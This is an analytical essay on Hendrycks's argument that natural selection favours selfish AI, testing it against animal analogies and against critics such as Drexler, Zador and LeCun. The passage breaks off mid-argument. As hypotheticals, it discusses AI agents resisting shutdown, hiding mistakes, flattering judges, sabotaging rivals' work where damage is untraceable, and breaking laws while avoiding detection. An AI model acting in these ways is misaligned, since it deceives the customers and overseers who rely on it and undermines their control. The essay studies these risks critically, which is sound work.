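# Arguing from Biology to AI Behaviour: Animal Examples, Circular Reasoning and What Selection Favours

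## The argument from nature to AI, and the terms it uses

People often predict how AI systems will behave by pointing to living things. Competition has left many animals with habits that humans would call ruthless. Male lions kill the cubs of rivals, and cuckoos trick other birds into raising cuckoo chicks. If companies and armies compete using AI systems, the reasoning goes, the systems that win will be ruthless too. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, trace the idea to 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw a time when humans would be to machines what the horse and the dog are to humans.

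Many early versions treated evolution as a climb towards perfection, with machines as the next step up. The most developed recent version drops the climb. It comes from Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper from the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Its argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution by natural selection tends to give rise to selfish behaviour.
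2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in the development of AI.
3. So the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with examples of animals, such as the lion and the cuckoo, and with a general reason. An organism that gives up some of its chances of reproducing to help others tends to leave fewer descendants than a neighbour that takes the help and returns nothing, so freeloaders can take over a population of helpers. He expects something similar among AI agents, which are systems that pursue tasks on their own rather than answering one question at a time. Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law and a competitor tells its agent only not to get caught. The second agent has more options. It may seldom use them, but it does better when a hidden offence would help, and other firms then copy its rule.

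He grants that nature is also full of cooperation, such as vampire bats feeding hungry companions and ants working for a queen. But he argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour will not protect humans. Animals return favours to those who can repay them, and humans would have little to offer an AI far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs.

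Hendrycks defends the second premise against the objection that humans build AI systems and can keep the ones they like. He thinks competition limits that choice. In his view, a company that keeps careful human checks on its AI will be slower than one that has dropped them, so managers tend to choose what competition requires. If some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less scrupulous ones and outcompete them. He therefore sees little use in separating natural from artificial selection. He counts selecting an AI for its competitiveness as natural selection, and he thinks this describes nearly all industrial AI development. Boudry and Friederich prefer a comparison with the breeding of domestic animals. Hendrycks thinks selection will be stronger the faster AI systems adapt, the more different systems there are and the more intense economic and international competition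 becomes. He doesn't think the outcome is settled, and much of the paper concerns remedies, from better training objectives to regulation.

Hendrycks aims to forecast how AI systems will behave without knowing how they will work inside. He notes that people predicted eclipses before they fully understood gravity, and formed the theory of evolution before they knew about DNA. His argument starts from which agents get copied. This distinguishes it from the better-known argument of instrumental convergence, which holds that an AI with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with the goal.

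### Lewontin's three conditions

The conditions for speaking of natural selection outside biology usually come from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's theory to three principles in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), calls this list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the process.

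- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
- Inheritance: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed how general these conditions are. Traits can be inherited through culture as well as genes. Resources need not be scarce, since two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Even molecules can evolve. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues had RNA molecules replicate in a simple mixture of chemicals and an enzyme. Copying mistakes produced mutants, one of which resisted a substance that hinders copying. With the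 substance present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. Without it, both doubled every minute.

In 1985 Lewontin reworded the condition on inheritance to require only that offspring resemble their parents, and the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* reproduces his wording. Hendrycks, drawing on Godfrey-Smith, gives a more precise statement in an appendix. For any trait Z, individuals must differ in Z; Z must correlate with how much information individuals leave behind, partly because Z causes the difference; and the variation in Z must carry over to later generations. The causal clause matters because a trait can accompany success without contributing to it, as the paint on a winning racing car does. A trait is *fitness-relevant* if it causes a variant to leave more or fewer copies in the setting under discussion.

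According to Hendrycks, AI easily meets the conditions. Variation arises because armies, corporations and individuals want different things from AI and will adapt it accordingly. Hendrycks calls inheritance "retention", and his lecture slides of the same title list three forms: developers copy a model outright, they modify an old one or reuse its design and data in a new one, and AI systems may imitate each other. Retention requires only some similarity between one version and the next, not a parent and child. As for fitness, people adopt accurate, cheap and efficient systems more readily than others. He adds that less welcome traits could also increase fitness, such as seeming more useful than one is or being hard to switch off. His example of evolution in software is web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer, and Microsoft built its replacement on the same underlying technology as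 Google's Chrome.

These conditions are so easy to meet that they cannot by themselves show which traits will spread. Hendrycks also applies them to car designs, musical genres and legal systems, and does not claim that all of these are dangerous. AI worries him because it can act on its own and compete with humans. Natural selection in the *minimal sense* is any process with variation, inheritance and differences in fitness, whoever or whatever does the selecting. *Blind selection* is the narrower case in which no agent with foresight chooses what gets copied. Lions evolved under blind selection, but human engineers and managers, who have foresight, make many of the choices that shape AI.

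### Fitness, selfishness and altruism

In biology, a variant's fitness is the number of copies or descendants it is expected to leave in a given environment, not its health or strength, as everyday English suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* compares fitness to fragility. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a fit organism can leave no offspring through bad luck. If fitness meant the actual number of offspring, the claim that the fittest leave the most offspring would be true by definition.

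The average number of offspring is not always a good measure of fitness, either. Suppose each member of one lineage leaves two offspring every year, while each member of another leaves one and three in alternate years. Both average two a year, but after two years the steady lineage has four descendants for each founder and the fluctuating one has three. Fitness depends just as much on the environment. In Spiegelman's RNA experiments, the resistant mutant was fitter than the original only when the substance it resisted was present.

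Biologists classify social behaviour by how it affects the fitness of the individual that acts and of the individual it affects, a scheme that goes back to W. D. Hamilton. In *Social semantics* (2007), West, Griffin and Gardner specify that these effects are measured over a whole lifetime and in absolute numbers of offspring, not just as an advantage over neighbours.

| Behaviour | Actor's fitness | Recipient's fitness | Example |
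|---|---|---|---|
| Selfishness | rises | falls | A male lion kills a rival's cubs |
| Altruism | falls | rises | A sterile worker ant tends the queen's young |
| Mutual benefit | rises | rises | A cleaner fish eats parasites off a larger fish |
| Spite | falls | falls | A sterile soldier larva of the wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* kills other larvae in the same caterpillar |

Spite can evolve, even though it seems as if it couldn't. The wasp soldier kills larvae that are less closely related to it than the larvae that then have more to eat, so genes like its own still spread.

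Nothing in the table refers to motive, so biological usage differs from ordinary speech. Calling a person selfish ordinarily means that they act out of self-interest and have little regard for anyone else's interests. An ant presumably has no conscious intentions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Biological Altruism* points out, so in the ordinary sense it is neither altruistic nor selfish. A creature that does have intentions can be selfish in one sense but not the other. For example, parents who really care about their children may raise more of them than parents who only pretend to. If so, selection favours genes that make their bearers unselfish in the ordinary sense.

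Hendrycks uses the biological sense. His slides define selfishness as behaviour that increases self-propagation at the expense of others, "not as a matter of intent". On this definition, an AI that takes over a task and puts people out of work has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of a human being. In the paper's appendix, Hendrycks says that information is what propagates. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic at the level of the bee but selfish at the level of the information it shares with the queen and its siblings. By the same reasoning, he calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not humans.

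He also warns that selfishness in this sense does not entail hoarding power or clinging to existence, since an agent may spread its information better by sharing power with its offspring or dying for its relatives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a later restatement, describes selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AIs at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret. Elsewhere the paper uses the word in something closer to its ordinary sense, as when Hendrycks writes that selfish AIs would have "no motivation to cooperate with humans", so readers have to check which sense is meant.

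### How an AI model comes to exist and spread

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that set how strongly the units of an artificial neural network act on one another. Copying the file copies the model exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred experts, divides building such a system into stages, and something different is selected at each.

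Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, a training program runs the model through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The result is a set of weights that does well on the data. A language model also picks up many human habits, because humans wrote most of what it learns from. Through this *imitation of human text*, the model acquires behaviour typical of an evolved creature without having undergone selection for it.

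In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the program strengthens whatever earns a reward. The reward sometimes reflects human preferences, and in mathematics and coding it can come from checking whether the answer is correct. Either way, this stage selects behaviour that scores well, and an answer that pleases a human judge might still fail a correctness check. Developers alternate between this kind of training and testing until a version meets their specifications.

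The company decides whether to release a model, and may shelve a version that is unsafe, too expensive to run or no better than the last one. It combines the version it keeps with other software, such as filters for harmful content or tools for accessing the web, and offers the product to the public or to other businesses. Some companies keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so they control how many copies run and when to retire them. Others publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them can keep running the model for as long as they want.

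Users and outside developers then choose among the available models based on price and quality, and perhaps also on habit or a model's pleasant manner. Their choices determine how many copies of each model run, which designs earn enough to fund a successor, and which ones competitors imitate.

A trait can therefore help a model at one stage and hurt it at another. Human judges might rate flattery highly in post-training, and customers might like it too, but a company worried about its reputation might test for it and withhold the model. Hendrycks is mainly concerned with the later stages, where firms and users choose among finished systems, though he also worries that training rewards AIs for saying what people already believe.

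### Three questions for the evidence

Evidence for and against the argument comes from animals, human evolution, mathematics, simulations, breeding, and the testing and everyday use of language models. Three questions apply to all of it, whether the comparison is reassuring or alarming.

Anyone who argues that an AI will have a trait because an animal has it has to name the pressure that produced the trait in the animal and find a corresponding pressure on AI models. Resistance was an advantage for Spiegelman's molecules, for example, because the mixture contained an inhibitor.

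If we define selfish traits as the ones that help their bearers spread, then the prediction that selfish traits will spread is true by definition, and we can't learn from it how any AI will act.

Selection in AI could mean a training program adjusting weights, a company comparing versions or a customer comparing products. These differ in what is selected and in who or what selects it. Proof that customers prefer the cheapest model would help predict which products become more common, but it wouldn't show whether those products deceive anyone.

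## Examples from animals: what a trait in nature shows about AI

Hendrycks illustrates the selfishness of evolved creatures with the lion, the cuckoo and the lancet liver fluke, a parasitic flatworm that changes how ants behave. His facts about them are largely right. Whether the examples bear on AI depends on why each behaviour spread and whether anything similar acts on AI models.

The fluke lives in three hosts in turn. Adults breed in the livers of grazing mammals, which excrete the eggs. Snails eat the eggs and later shed larvae in balls of slime, which ants eat. The larvae can breed only inside another grazing mammal, but these mammals don't hunt ants. At least one larva settles in a nerve centre in the ant's head. The ant then climbs a plant and clamps its jaws onto it, where a grazing animal may swallow it with the leaves. Gasque and Fredensborg (2023), in *Expression of trematode-induced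 zombie-ant behavior is strongly associated with temperature*, recorded 1,264 ants doing this in a Danish forest. Most hung on early and late in the day, when it was cool and the grazers were presumably feeding. They let go as the day warmed, which probably protects both ant and parasite from overheating.

The larva in the ant's head probably can't infect the mammal that eats the ant. But according to *Clonemate cotransmission supports a role for kin selection in a puppeteer parasite*, it is often genetically identical to larvae in the ant's abdomen, which can. In the biological sense, then, the fluke is selfish towards the ant and altruistic towards its clones. Both behaviours follow from its circumstances, because the fluke's line continues only if a mammal eats the ant, and the larvae that benefit carry the same genes as the one that gives up its chance to breed.

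The cuckoo leaves other birds to raise its chicks, so it can find more food and lay more eggs. This works only because host birds can't reliably tell a cuckoo's egg from their own. Similarly, human judges in post-training may reward an AI's wrong answer because it looks right. But the case for that worry rests on how well the judges can check answers, which researchers can measure directly, and the cuckoo example adds no evidence for it.

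### Why male lions kill cubs

When a group of male lions takes over a pride, they keep it for about two years on average, until rivals drive them out or they move on. A lioness whose cubs survive doesn't come into heat again until those cubs are at least 18 months old, but one that loses her cubs resumes mating within days or weeks, with whichever males are living in the pride.

Killing cubs therefore saves the new males time. The saving is smaller than it appears from these figures, because many cubs die young anyway and their mothers then mate again early. If we count those mothers too, a lioness in a pride with no takeover typically conceives again about 12.3 months after giving birth. A lioness that loses small cubs in a takeover conceives about 4.4 months after the loss, a difference of roughly eight months.

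Suppose the new males find a lioness with newborn cubs. Pregnancy lasts a little under four months, and the next takeover will endanger any cub younger than about nine months. If the males kill the cubs, their own will reach nine months about 17 months after the takeover. If they wait, their own will reach that age eight months later, at about 25 months, and by then the average group of males has gone. This arithmetic is rough and uses typical values, but it shows why a gene for sparing other males' cubs would tend to disappear. Hendrycks cites an estimate that infanticide causes a quarter of cub deaths.

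Biologists first proposed this explanation for the Hanuman langur, a monkey. *A test of male infanticide as a reproductive tactic* applies it to a fish and gives three conditions under which the theory predicts such killing: a new, unrelated animal has replaced the dominant breeder, losing her young makes the mother ready to mate, and the killer then breeds with her sooner or more successfully than he otherwise would.

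These conditions help to predict where the behaviour occurs. There is strong evidence that male brown bears kill cubs so that they can mate with the mother. Brown bears have a fixed mating season, and many biologists had presumed that the behaviour would be rare in such animals because the mother would have to come into heat again almost at once. Steyaert, Swenson and Zedrosser (2014), in *Litter loss triggers estrus in a nonsocial seasonal breeder*, examined records from 1986 to 2011 and found that more than 91% of females that lost a whole litter during the mating season mated again and gave birth in the next birthing season.

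Other animals kill infants for other reasons. In thirty years of observing spotted hyenas in Kenya, researchers saw only adult females kill infants, usually females that outranked the victim's mother, so the killers can't have been trying to mate with the mothers. Infanticide has apparently evolved three times among rodents, but *Bears are simply voles writ large* reports no evidence that it evolved there as a way for males to gain matings. Someone who knew only that a species kills infants wouldn't know which of these pressures to look for in AI.

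### Looking for a counterpart in AI

An argument from analogy usually starts with two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that the other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The argument is weak because Reid had little reason to think that any of these features produces life.

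In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse set two conditions for a good argument by analogy. The known similarities must be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the feature we want to predict, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to that link. Paul Bartha's 2010 revision of her account requires a clear connection in the familiar case between the shared features and the predicted one, and some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case.

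Bartha's version is looser because an analogy can be good even when nobody knows what causes the properties to go together. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its power to melt metals. He predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning, as it did laboratory electricity, and proposed an experiment to test this. He didn't know why the properties went together. It is harder to excuse an argument from evolution for leaving the cause unknown, because the pressure that produced the animal's behaviour is the whole reason for expecting the same behaviour in AI.

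More similarities don't always make an analogy stronger. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But life probably had a better chance on ancient Mars, because cold hinders it.

Hesse set out analogies in two columns, with the familiar case on the left. For the lion, with a business customer in the place of the lioness, the table might look like this:

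| What makes killing cubs pay | What would have to be true of AI |
|---|---|
| New males displace the cubs' fathers | A customer replaces one developer's model with another's |
| Nursing delays the lioness's next conception | Work begun with the old model delays full use of the new one |
| Killing the cubs shortens the delay | Wrecking that work shortens the delay |
| The lioness mates with whichever males are in the pride | The customer gives more work to the model that did the damage |
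| Sons inherit the tendency | The developer carries the tendency into later versions |

Customers do change suppliers, and old projects do make it harder for them to switch. An AI agent with access to a company's files might also be able to wreck a project. The comparison is weakest in the fourth row, because a customer who discovers sabotage can cancel the contract and buy from someone else, whereas the lioness mates with the males that are there. Sabotage would therefore help a model spread only if nobody traced the damage to it or the customer had no other supplier. The last row is also doubtful, because the developer would have to see the extra sales without seeing what caused them, or know the cause and not care.

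Computing hardware resembles the lioness in that a chip running one model can't give its full capacity to another. But people usually decide which model to run. If they choose a model because its rival is too expensive, the chosen model gains chips without attacking anything, and its success gives no advantage to a tendency to attack.

This analysis of the lion example gives no general reason to expect AI models to destroy their rivals' work, but it suggests we should worry when damage is hard to trace and customers are locked in. Hendrycks's example of a firm that tells its agent only to avoid getting caught breaking the law depends on a similar condition.

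### Possible, common or likely

An example from nature might support the claim that a trait is possible, that it is common, or that we should expect it in a particular setting. One well-documented species is enough to show that a trait is possible. Lions prove that selection can lead animals to kill infants without malice or design. This is a useful reply to people who think an AI could do harm only if someone gave it harmful intentions, and Hendrycks uses the examples partly to make this point.

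Many good analogies show only that an idea is worth testing. In a letter of 1860, Darwin wrote that the comparison with domestic breeding, together with what was known of variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree". He took this as a reason to test the idea against a large number of other facts.

A list of striking animals leaves out the cases in which a trait could have evolved but didn't, so it can't show that the trait is common. Even an accurate count would describe only living things, most of which live under conditions unlike those of an AI model. Showing that a trait is likely in AI requires identifying what caused it in nature and giving evidence that the same cause is present in AI.

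A list of cooperative species is just as easy to compile. It could include cleaner fish, worker ants and the gut bacteria that help humans digest food. The Amazonian tree *Duroia hirsuta* depends on ants that live on it and defend it, and in a twelve-year survey more than 94% of the trees without ants died. Someone could argue from such a list that AI models, which depend on humans for electricity and business, will become our devoted partners. That argument has the same fault as arguing from lions that AI will be ruthless.

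Closely related animals can also differ in how they affect the same host. Four species of ant compete to live on the same kind of acacia in Kenya. Two defend the tree against plant-eating animals and let it grow. Another defends it but destroys its flowers and prunes its growing tips. The fourth defends it poorly and displaces the other ants. A forecaster who knew only that an ant lived on these acacias couldn't tell whether it helped the tree.

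Besides his list, Hendrycks argues that kinship and the return of favours won't protect humans. This argument does concern causes, so it has to be judged by whether he is right about them.

### When unrelated species evolve the same trait

Animal evidence is much more informative when the same trait has evolved independently in several lineages, which biologists call convergent evolution. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar, 2023) gives the example of sharks and dolphins, whose distant ancestors looked very different. Both lineages came to need to swim fast without wasting energy, and both evolved much the same shape. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that other traits that have evolved repeatedly may point to pressures strong and general enough to act on AI as well.

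Convergence, where separate lineages evolve the same trait, makes shared conditions a more likely explanation for the trait and shared ancestry a less likely one. Counting the species that have the trait doesn't do this. Many animals have hooves, but Kulveit and Hadshar attribute this to a shared ancestor. The number of hoofed species shows that hooves do their owners no great harm, but not that other animals in the same conditions would evolve them.

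Biologists can also test a proposed cause by comparing separate lineages. One hypothesis is that intelligence evolves when animals need social skills. A reader of Kulveit and Hadshar's essay objected that octopuses and squid are intelligent, though few are social. The reply was that the pressure towards intelligence may come from having to predict other members of the same species, which a solitary animal also has to do when it courts a mate or deceives a rival.

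Two of Hendrycks's three examples are cases of convergence. Like the fluke, two kinds of fungus make ants leave the nest and bite into plants. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* puts the last common ancestor of these fungi more than 500 million years ago. Infanticide like the lion's also occurs in langurs and bears, and *Sexually Selected Infanticide in a Polygynous Bat* describes a bat whose pup's death halved the time she would have been infertile from nursing.

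Species converge on a trait only where they share the conditions for it. *Contingency*, a follow-up to Kulveit and Hadshar's essay, points out that the shark's shape evolved at least three times, in sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, but only among animals with a backbone. Squid and lobsters also hunt in the sea and look nothing like sharks. Trees evolved many times, but only among plants with internal vessels for carrying water, and such plants evolved once. The many origins of trees therefore can't show what would have happened without those vessels. The vessels' single origin doesn't prove that they were a lucky accident, though, since the first plants to have them may have left no room for competitors.

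In the same way, langurs, bears, bats and lions are all mammals, and in all of them a mother who loses her young may mate again sooner. Adding more mammals to the list would not show whether AI has a counterpart to nursing. *Contingency* recommends asking what any trait predicted for AI depends on. For example, it suggests that situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use, may depend on learning from the results of one's own actions. If so, a model trained without such feedback would be less likely to develop it.

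AI systems sometimes converge with living things. Programs that classify images learn categories that largely match human ones. But *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) describes the agreement as superficial, because a little deliberate searching finds pictures that a network confidently misclassifies. The essay treats this as a case where the result depends on how the system is built as well as on the world it learns about.

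### What organisms need and AI does not

Almost every animal acts to stay alive, so self-preservation looks like a very strong case of convergence. In *The Resource Frame* (revised in January 2026), the engineer Eric Drexler examines what self-preservation depends on. He calls the habit of expecting AI to resemble an organism the "creature frame". People who think this way expect any really intelligent system to have its own goals, protect itself and resist limits. Drexler prefers the "resource frame", in which AI is a supply of abilities that people can combine and direct.

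Drexler lists several things that organisms need and AI can do without:

- Continuity. Every animal alive today comes from an unbroken line of ancestors that stayed alive long enough to reproduce. People can start an AI model when they need it and stop it afterwards, and the stored file will still work.
- Reproduction. A species that doesn't reproduce disappears. Engineers build and copy AI models, so the models don't have to.
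- Acting in order to survive. An animal that does nothing starves. A model can wait indefinitely and respond only when someone gives it a task.

Drexler traces these differences to what gets selected. Evolution acted on whole organisms, so animals have the abilities they have because those abilities helped their ancestors reproduce, or came along with abilities that did. AI developers select for good performance on tasks, and the training objective doesn't include the model's own survival. He concludes that current development doesn't by default make survival a basic drive that organises everything else.

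Drexler still accepts that AI systems can pursue goals, including survival. He says they may pick up such behaviour by imitating human text, through reinforcement learning or by design. He thinks behaviour learned this way depends more on context than an animal's drives do, and is easier to change. He also does not think AI is safe. He expects selection to favour systems that please people, and fears that they may weaken human judgement, much as social media feeds designed to hold attention have spread addiction and polarisation.

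Drexler's list identifies real gaps in the comparison with animals, but developers may still choose to build in features that AI can do without. A company might want an agent that runs for months, remembers its work and guards against interruption. Drexler replies that an AI can keep knowledge and skills without a self to protect. For example, many copies can share what each one learns, so no single copy matters. Whether most companies will build AI that way depends on engineering and markets, and we can't settle it by comparing AI with organisms.

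Drexler also argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on people who think in the creature frame, because they have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some safe designs exist. This is a fair reply to anyone who believes that intelligence alone brings a will to survive. It doesn't answer Hendrycks, who accepts that safe systems are possible but expects unsafe ones to outcompete them, partly because an AI that is hard to remove tends to stay in use. To answer him, Drexler would need evidence that customers keep systems because they are useful, and rarely because they are hard to remove.

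### The reassuring argument from evolution

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, go further than Drexler. They argue that intelligence is an adaptation, like horns or the ability to fly, and no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", so they had no need to evolve one, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. Zador and LeCun conclude that robots will remain under human command even in the worst case.

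Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are different things. But AI won't necessarily lack a drive just because it lacks the evolutionary history that gave animals that drive. Aircraft, for example, can fly without having evolved wings as birds did. An AI model might come to protect itself because it imitates human text, or because staying switched on helps with some other goal. Zador and LeCun have removed one reason for expecting a survival drive, but they would need to rule out the others before they could say that AI won't have one.

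Their premise that AI has never been selected also needs qualifying. AI models haven't gone through the blind selection that shaped animals, but they do undergo natural selection in the minimal sense. This selection needn't produce a survival instinct, but we can't rule one out on the grounds that AI has never been selected.

Zador and LeCun point out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and that orangutans, also highly intelligent, live mostly alone. They suggest that if humans had evolved from such animals, we might think of intelligence as an aid to cooperation. They acknowledge that male elephants often fight for dominance and that male orangutans sometimes fight over females, but propose that dominance-seeking is associated more with testosterone than with intelligence.

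The elephants are good evidence that an intelligent animal needn't live in a hierarchy. But they have the same weakness as the lion example when used as a guide to AI, because their peaceful groups also have causes, and Zador and LeCun don't show that those causes act on AI. An AI's lack of testosterone would be reassuring only if nothing else could lead it to seek power.

### The alpha wolf

Sometimes the claim about the animal is wrong. Many people believe that a wolf pack is a group of rivals led by an "alpha" that fought its way to the top, an idea that came largely from studies of captive wolves. In the mid-twentieth century, researchers put together unrelated adults from various places, and these wolves formed hierarchies. Rudolf Schenkel, an influential researcher, assumed in 1947 that wild packs also came together at the start of each winter.

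A typical wild wolf pack is a family. *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs* (Mech, 1999) describes thirteen summers on Ellesmere Island, in the Canadian Arctic, with a pack that had grown used to Mech and let him watch from as close as a metre. The leaders were a breeding pair, and the others were mostly their offspring. The young deferred to their parents, and the mother to the father, by lowering their bodies and licking. Mech never saw a contest for dominance. Rank didn't decide who ate, since wolves of every rank tried to keep whatever food they had. Most young wolves leave at one or two years old to find a mate and start a pack, so they have little reason to fight their parents for control. Mech compared drawing conclusions about wild packs from captive ones to drawing conclusions about human families from people in refugee camps.

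The lion example is now a standard case, but it faced a similar challenge. In the late 1990s, biologists still disputed whether male lions killed cubs, partly because such killings are infrequent and quick.

The correction means wolves no longer support the claim that AI agents will naturally fight for rank, but it doesn't show that the agents will get along. Wild wolves live peacefully in packs because they are relatives and the young can leave, and agents that work for competing companies may have nothing similar. Captive wolves might be the closer comparison if the agents were confined together and competing for something only a few could have.

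Wild wolves sometimes compete for rank. Mech thought "alpha" might still suit the few large packs with several litters. According to Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?*, such packs form in Yellowstone National Park, where elk are plentiful and neighbouring packs may attack a young wolf that leaves home. One pack there reached 37 members in 2001. When a pack has more than one breeding pair, its members may compete to breed. The wolf researcher David Ausband thinks the dominant female in such a pack deserves to be called an alpha.

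## Circular reasoning about selfishness and fitness

Mech corrected the story about wolves by watching them. The argument from nature to AI also contains mistakes in reasoning, which better fieldwork won't expose. An argument is circular when one of its premises already contains the conclusion. Arguments about selfishness are prone to this because biologists and ordinary speakers use the word differently, and because almost any successful creature can look selfish.

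### Selfish by definition

In the simplest case, the definition supplies the conclusion:

1. A selfish trait is one that increases its own propagation. *(Faulty step)*
2. Natural selection spreads traits that increase their own propagation.
3. So natural selection spreads selfish traits.

The conclusion follows, but it is true of every trait that spreads, whatever the trait does to anyone else. By the same reasoning, floppy ears in dogs are selfish because breeders like them and breed from the dogs that have them. Boudry and Friederich use cocker spaniels to make a similar point about Richard Dawkins's "selfish gene", a metaphor that treats a gene as if it schemed to get itself copied. Saying that spaniel genes trick breeders into copying them by producing irresistibly cute dogs isn't strictly wrong, but it is misleading and adds nothing, because people's taste for floppy ears already explains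 why such ears spread. They think the metaphor is useful mainly where no intentional agent is doing the selecting.

In his slides, Hendrycks avoids the problem by requiring that selfish behaviour come at the expense of others. In his paper, he says only that it "often" does, and his examples include AIs so charming or funny that people grow attached to them and object to switching them off. He has emotional dependency in mind, which can be a real harm, but if winning affection is enough to make something selfish, the spaniel also counts as selfish.

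The argument is no longer circular if we define a selfish trait as one that raises one individual's fitness and lowers another's. "Natural selection favours selfish traits" is then a substantive claim, but it is false as a general rule, because selection also spreads traits that benefit both sides or lower nobody's fitness. Anyone who applies the claim to AI has to show that the traits that spread among AI systems will be the harmful ones.

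Hendrycks makes a similar mistake about survival when he writes that an AI that doesn't preserve itself is "by definition" less likely to propagate. This doesn't follow from any definition. If users like a chatbot that lets them end any conversation, the company will run more copies of it. His claim that an AI tends to stay in use when removing it would disrupt a firm's work is better, because it is a causal claim that could turn out to be false. For example, customers who foresee the disruption may refuse to buy such an AI.

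### "Survival of the fittest"

Biologists have faced the same charge of circularity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opponents of natural selection have long complained that its supporters define fitness by rates of reproduction. "Survival of the fittest" then means only that the organisms that reproduce most leave the most offspring. This is a tautology, a statement that is true because of what its words mean, so it can't explain anything. For example, saying that the resistant molecules took over in Spiegelman's experiments because they were fitter explains nothing if "fitter" only means that they took over.

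Robert Brandon in 1978 and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979 independently proposed a solution, the propensity interpretation of fitness. It defines fitness by the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave, given its physical make-up and environment. If lightning kills one of two genetically identical squirrels before it breeds, and the other raises ten young, the two were still equally fit because the difference was due to chance.

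Expected success has physical causes, which researchers can examine before the two kinds compete. Suppose a researcher keeps Spiegelman's mutant and original molecules in separate tubes with the inhibitor and again finds doubling times of 2.0 minutes for the mutant and 4.1 for the original. If equal numbers of both are then put into one tube with the inhibitor and plenty of raw material, after twenty minutes the mutant should have doubled ten times and the original a little under five, leaving about 35 mutants for every original. Without the inhibitor, neither kind has an advantage, so their numbers should stay equal. Either prediction could fail, for example if the two kinds interfered with each other.

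The repair doesn't make the slogan informative. "Organisms with more expected offspring will probably leave more" is still close to a truism, like "a coin weighted towards heads will probably land on heads more often". The informative claims are about causes, such as the claim that a particular mutation protects a molecule against a particular substance. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity view and includes causes in the definition of fitness, which is a probabilistic ability to survive and reproduce that rests on heritable physical traits. Fitness in this sense is always relative to a particular environment, population and stated number of generations.

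Forecasts about AI can avoid circularity in the same way. A forecast that selection will favour some trait has to describe the trait without mentioning its success, name the setting, and explain why people or programs in that setting would make more copies of a model that has it. "Models that hide their mistakes will gain customers among firms that can't check the work" meets this standard. A company could test it by randomly giving customers one of two versions that differ only in how openly they report mistakes, then comparing renewal rates. The forecast would fail if customers later discovered the hidden mistakes and left.

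A large number of copies doesn't prove that a model's own traits made it successful. Hendrycks notes that Microsoft's monopoly helped Internet Explorer, because some websites required it and users couldn't remove it. Its popularity during the monopoly was therefore poor evidence that people preferred it. Boudry and Friederich, following Godfrey-Smith, hold that the more a population's differences in success depend on the individuals' own features, the more closely its evolution resembles the standard biological cases.

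Hendrycks concludes that once Lewontin's conditions hold, natural selection is certain and the only open question is how intense it will be. But the direction of selection is also open, because neither Lewontin's conditions nor the Price equation, the standard formula for evolutionary change, is enough by itself to predict which traits will spread. For example, if customers can recognise accurate answers and pay for them, stronger competition should produce accurate models faster.

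Reassuring arguments can be circular in the same way. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted in 2015 that AI systems failing to do what people want would be unfit and quickly disappear. Domingos is right by definition if "fit" means "does what we want", but if it means "likely to leave many copies", his prediction depends on whether customers can tell good work from work that only looks good.

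### Evolutionary and functional altruism

An argument can also start with a sound definition and exchange it for another one along the way:

1. Natural selection favours AIs that are selfish in the biological sense.
2. AIs that are selfish in the biological sense are also selfish in the ordinary sense. *(Faulty step)*
3. So natural selection favours AIs that are selfish in the ordinary sense.

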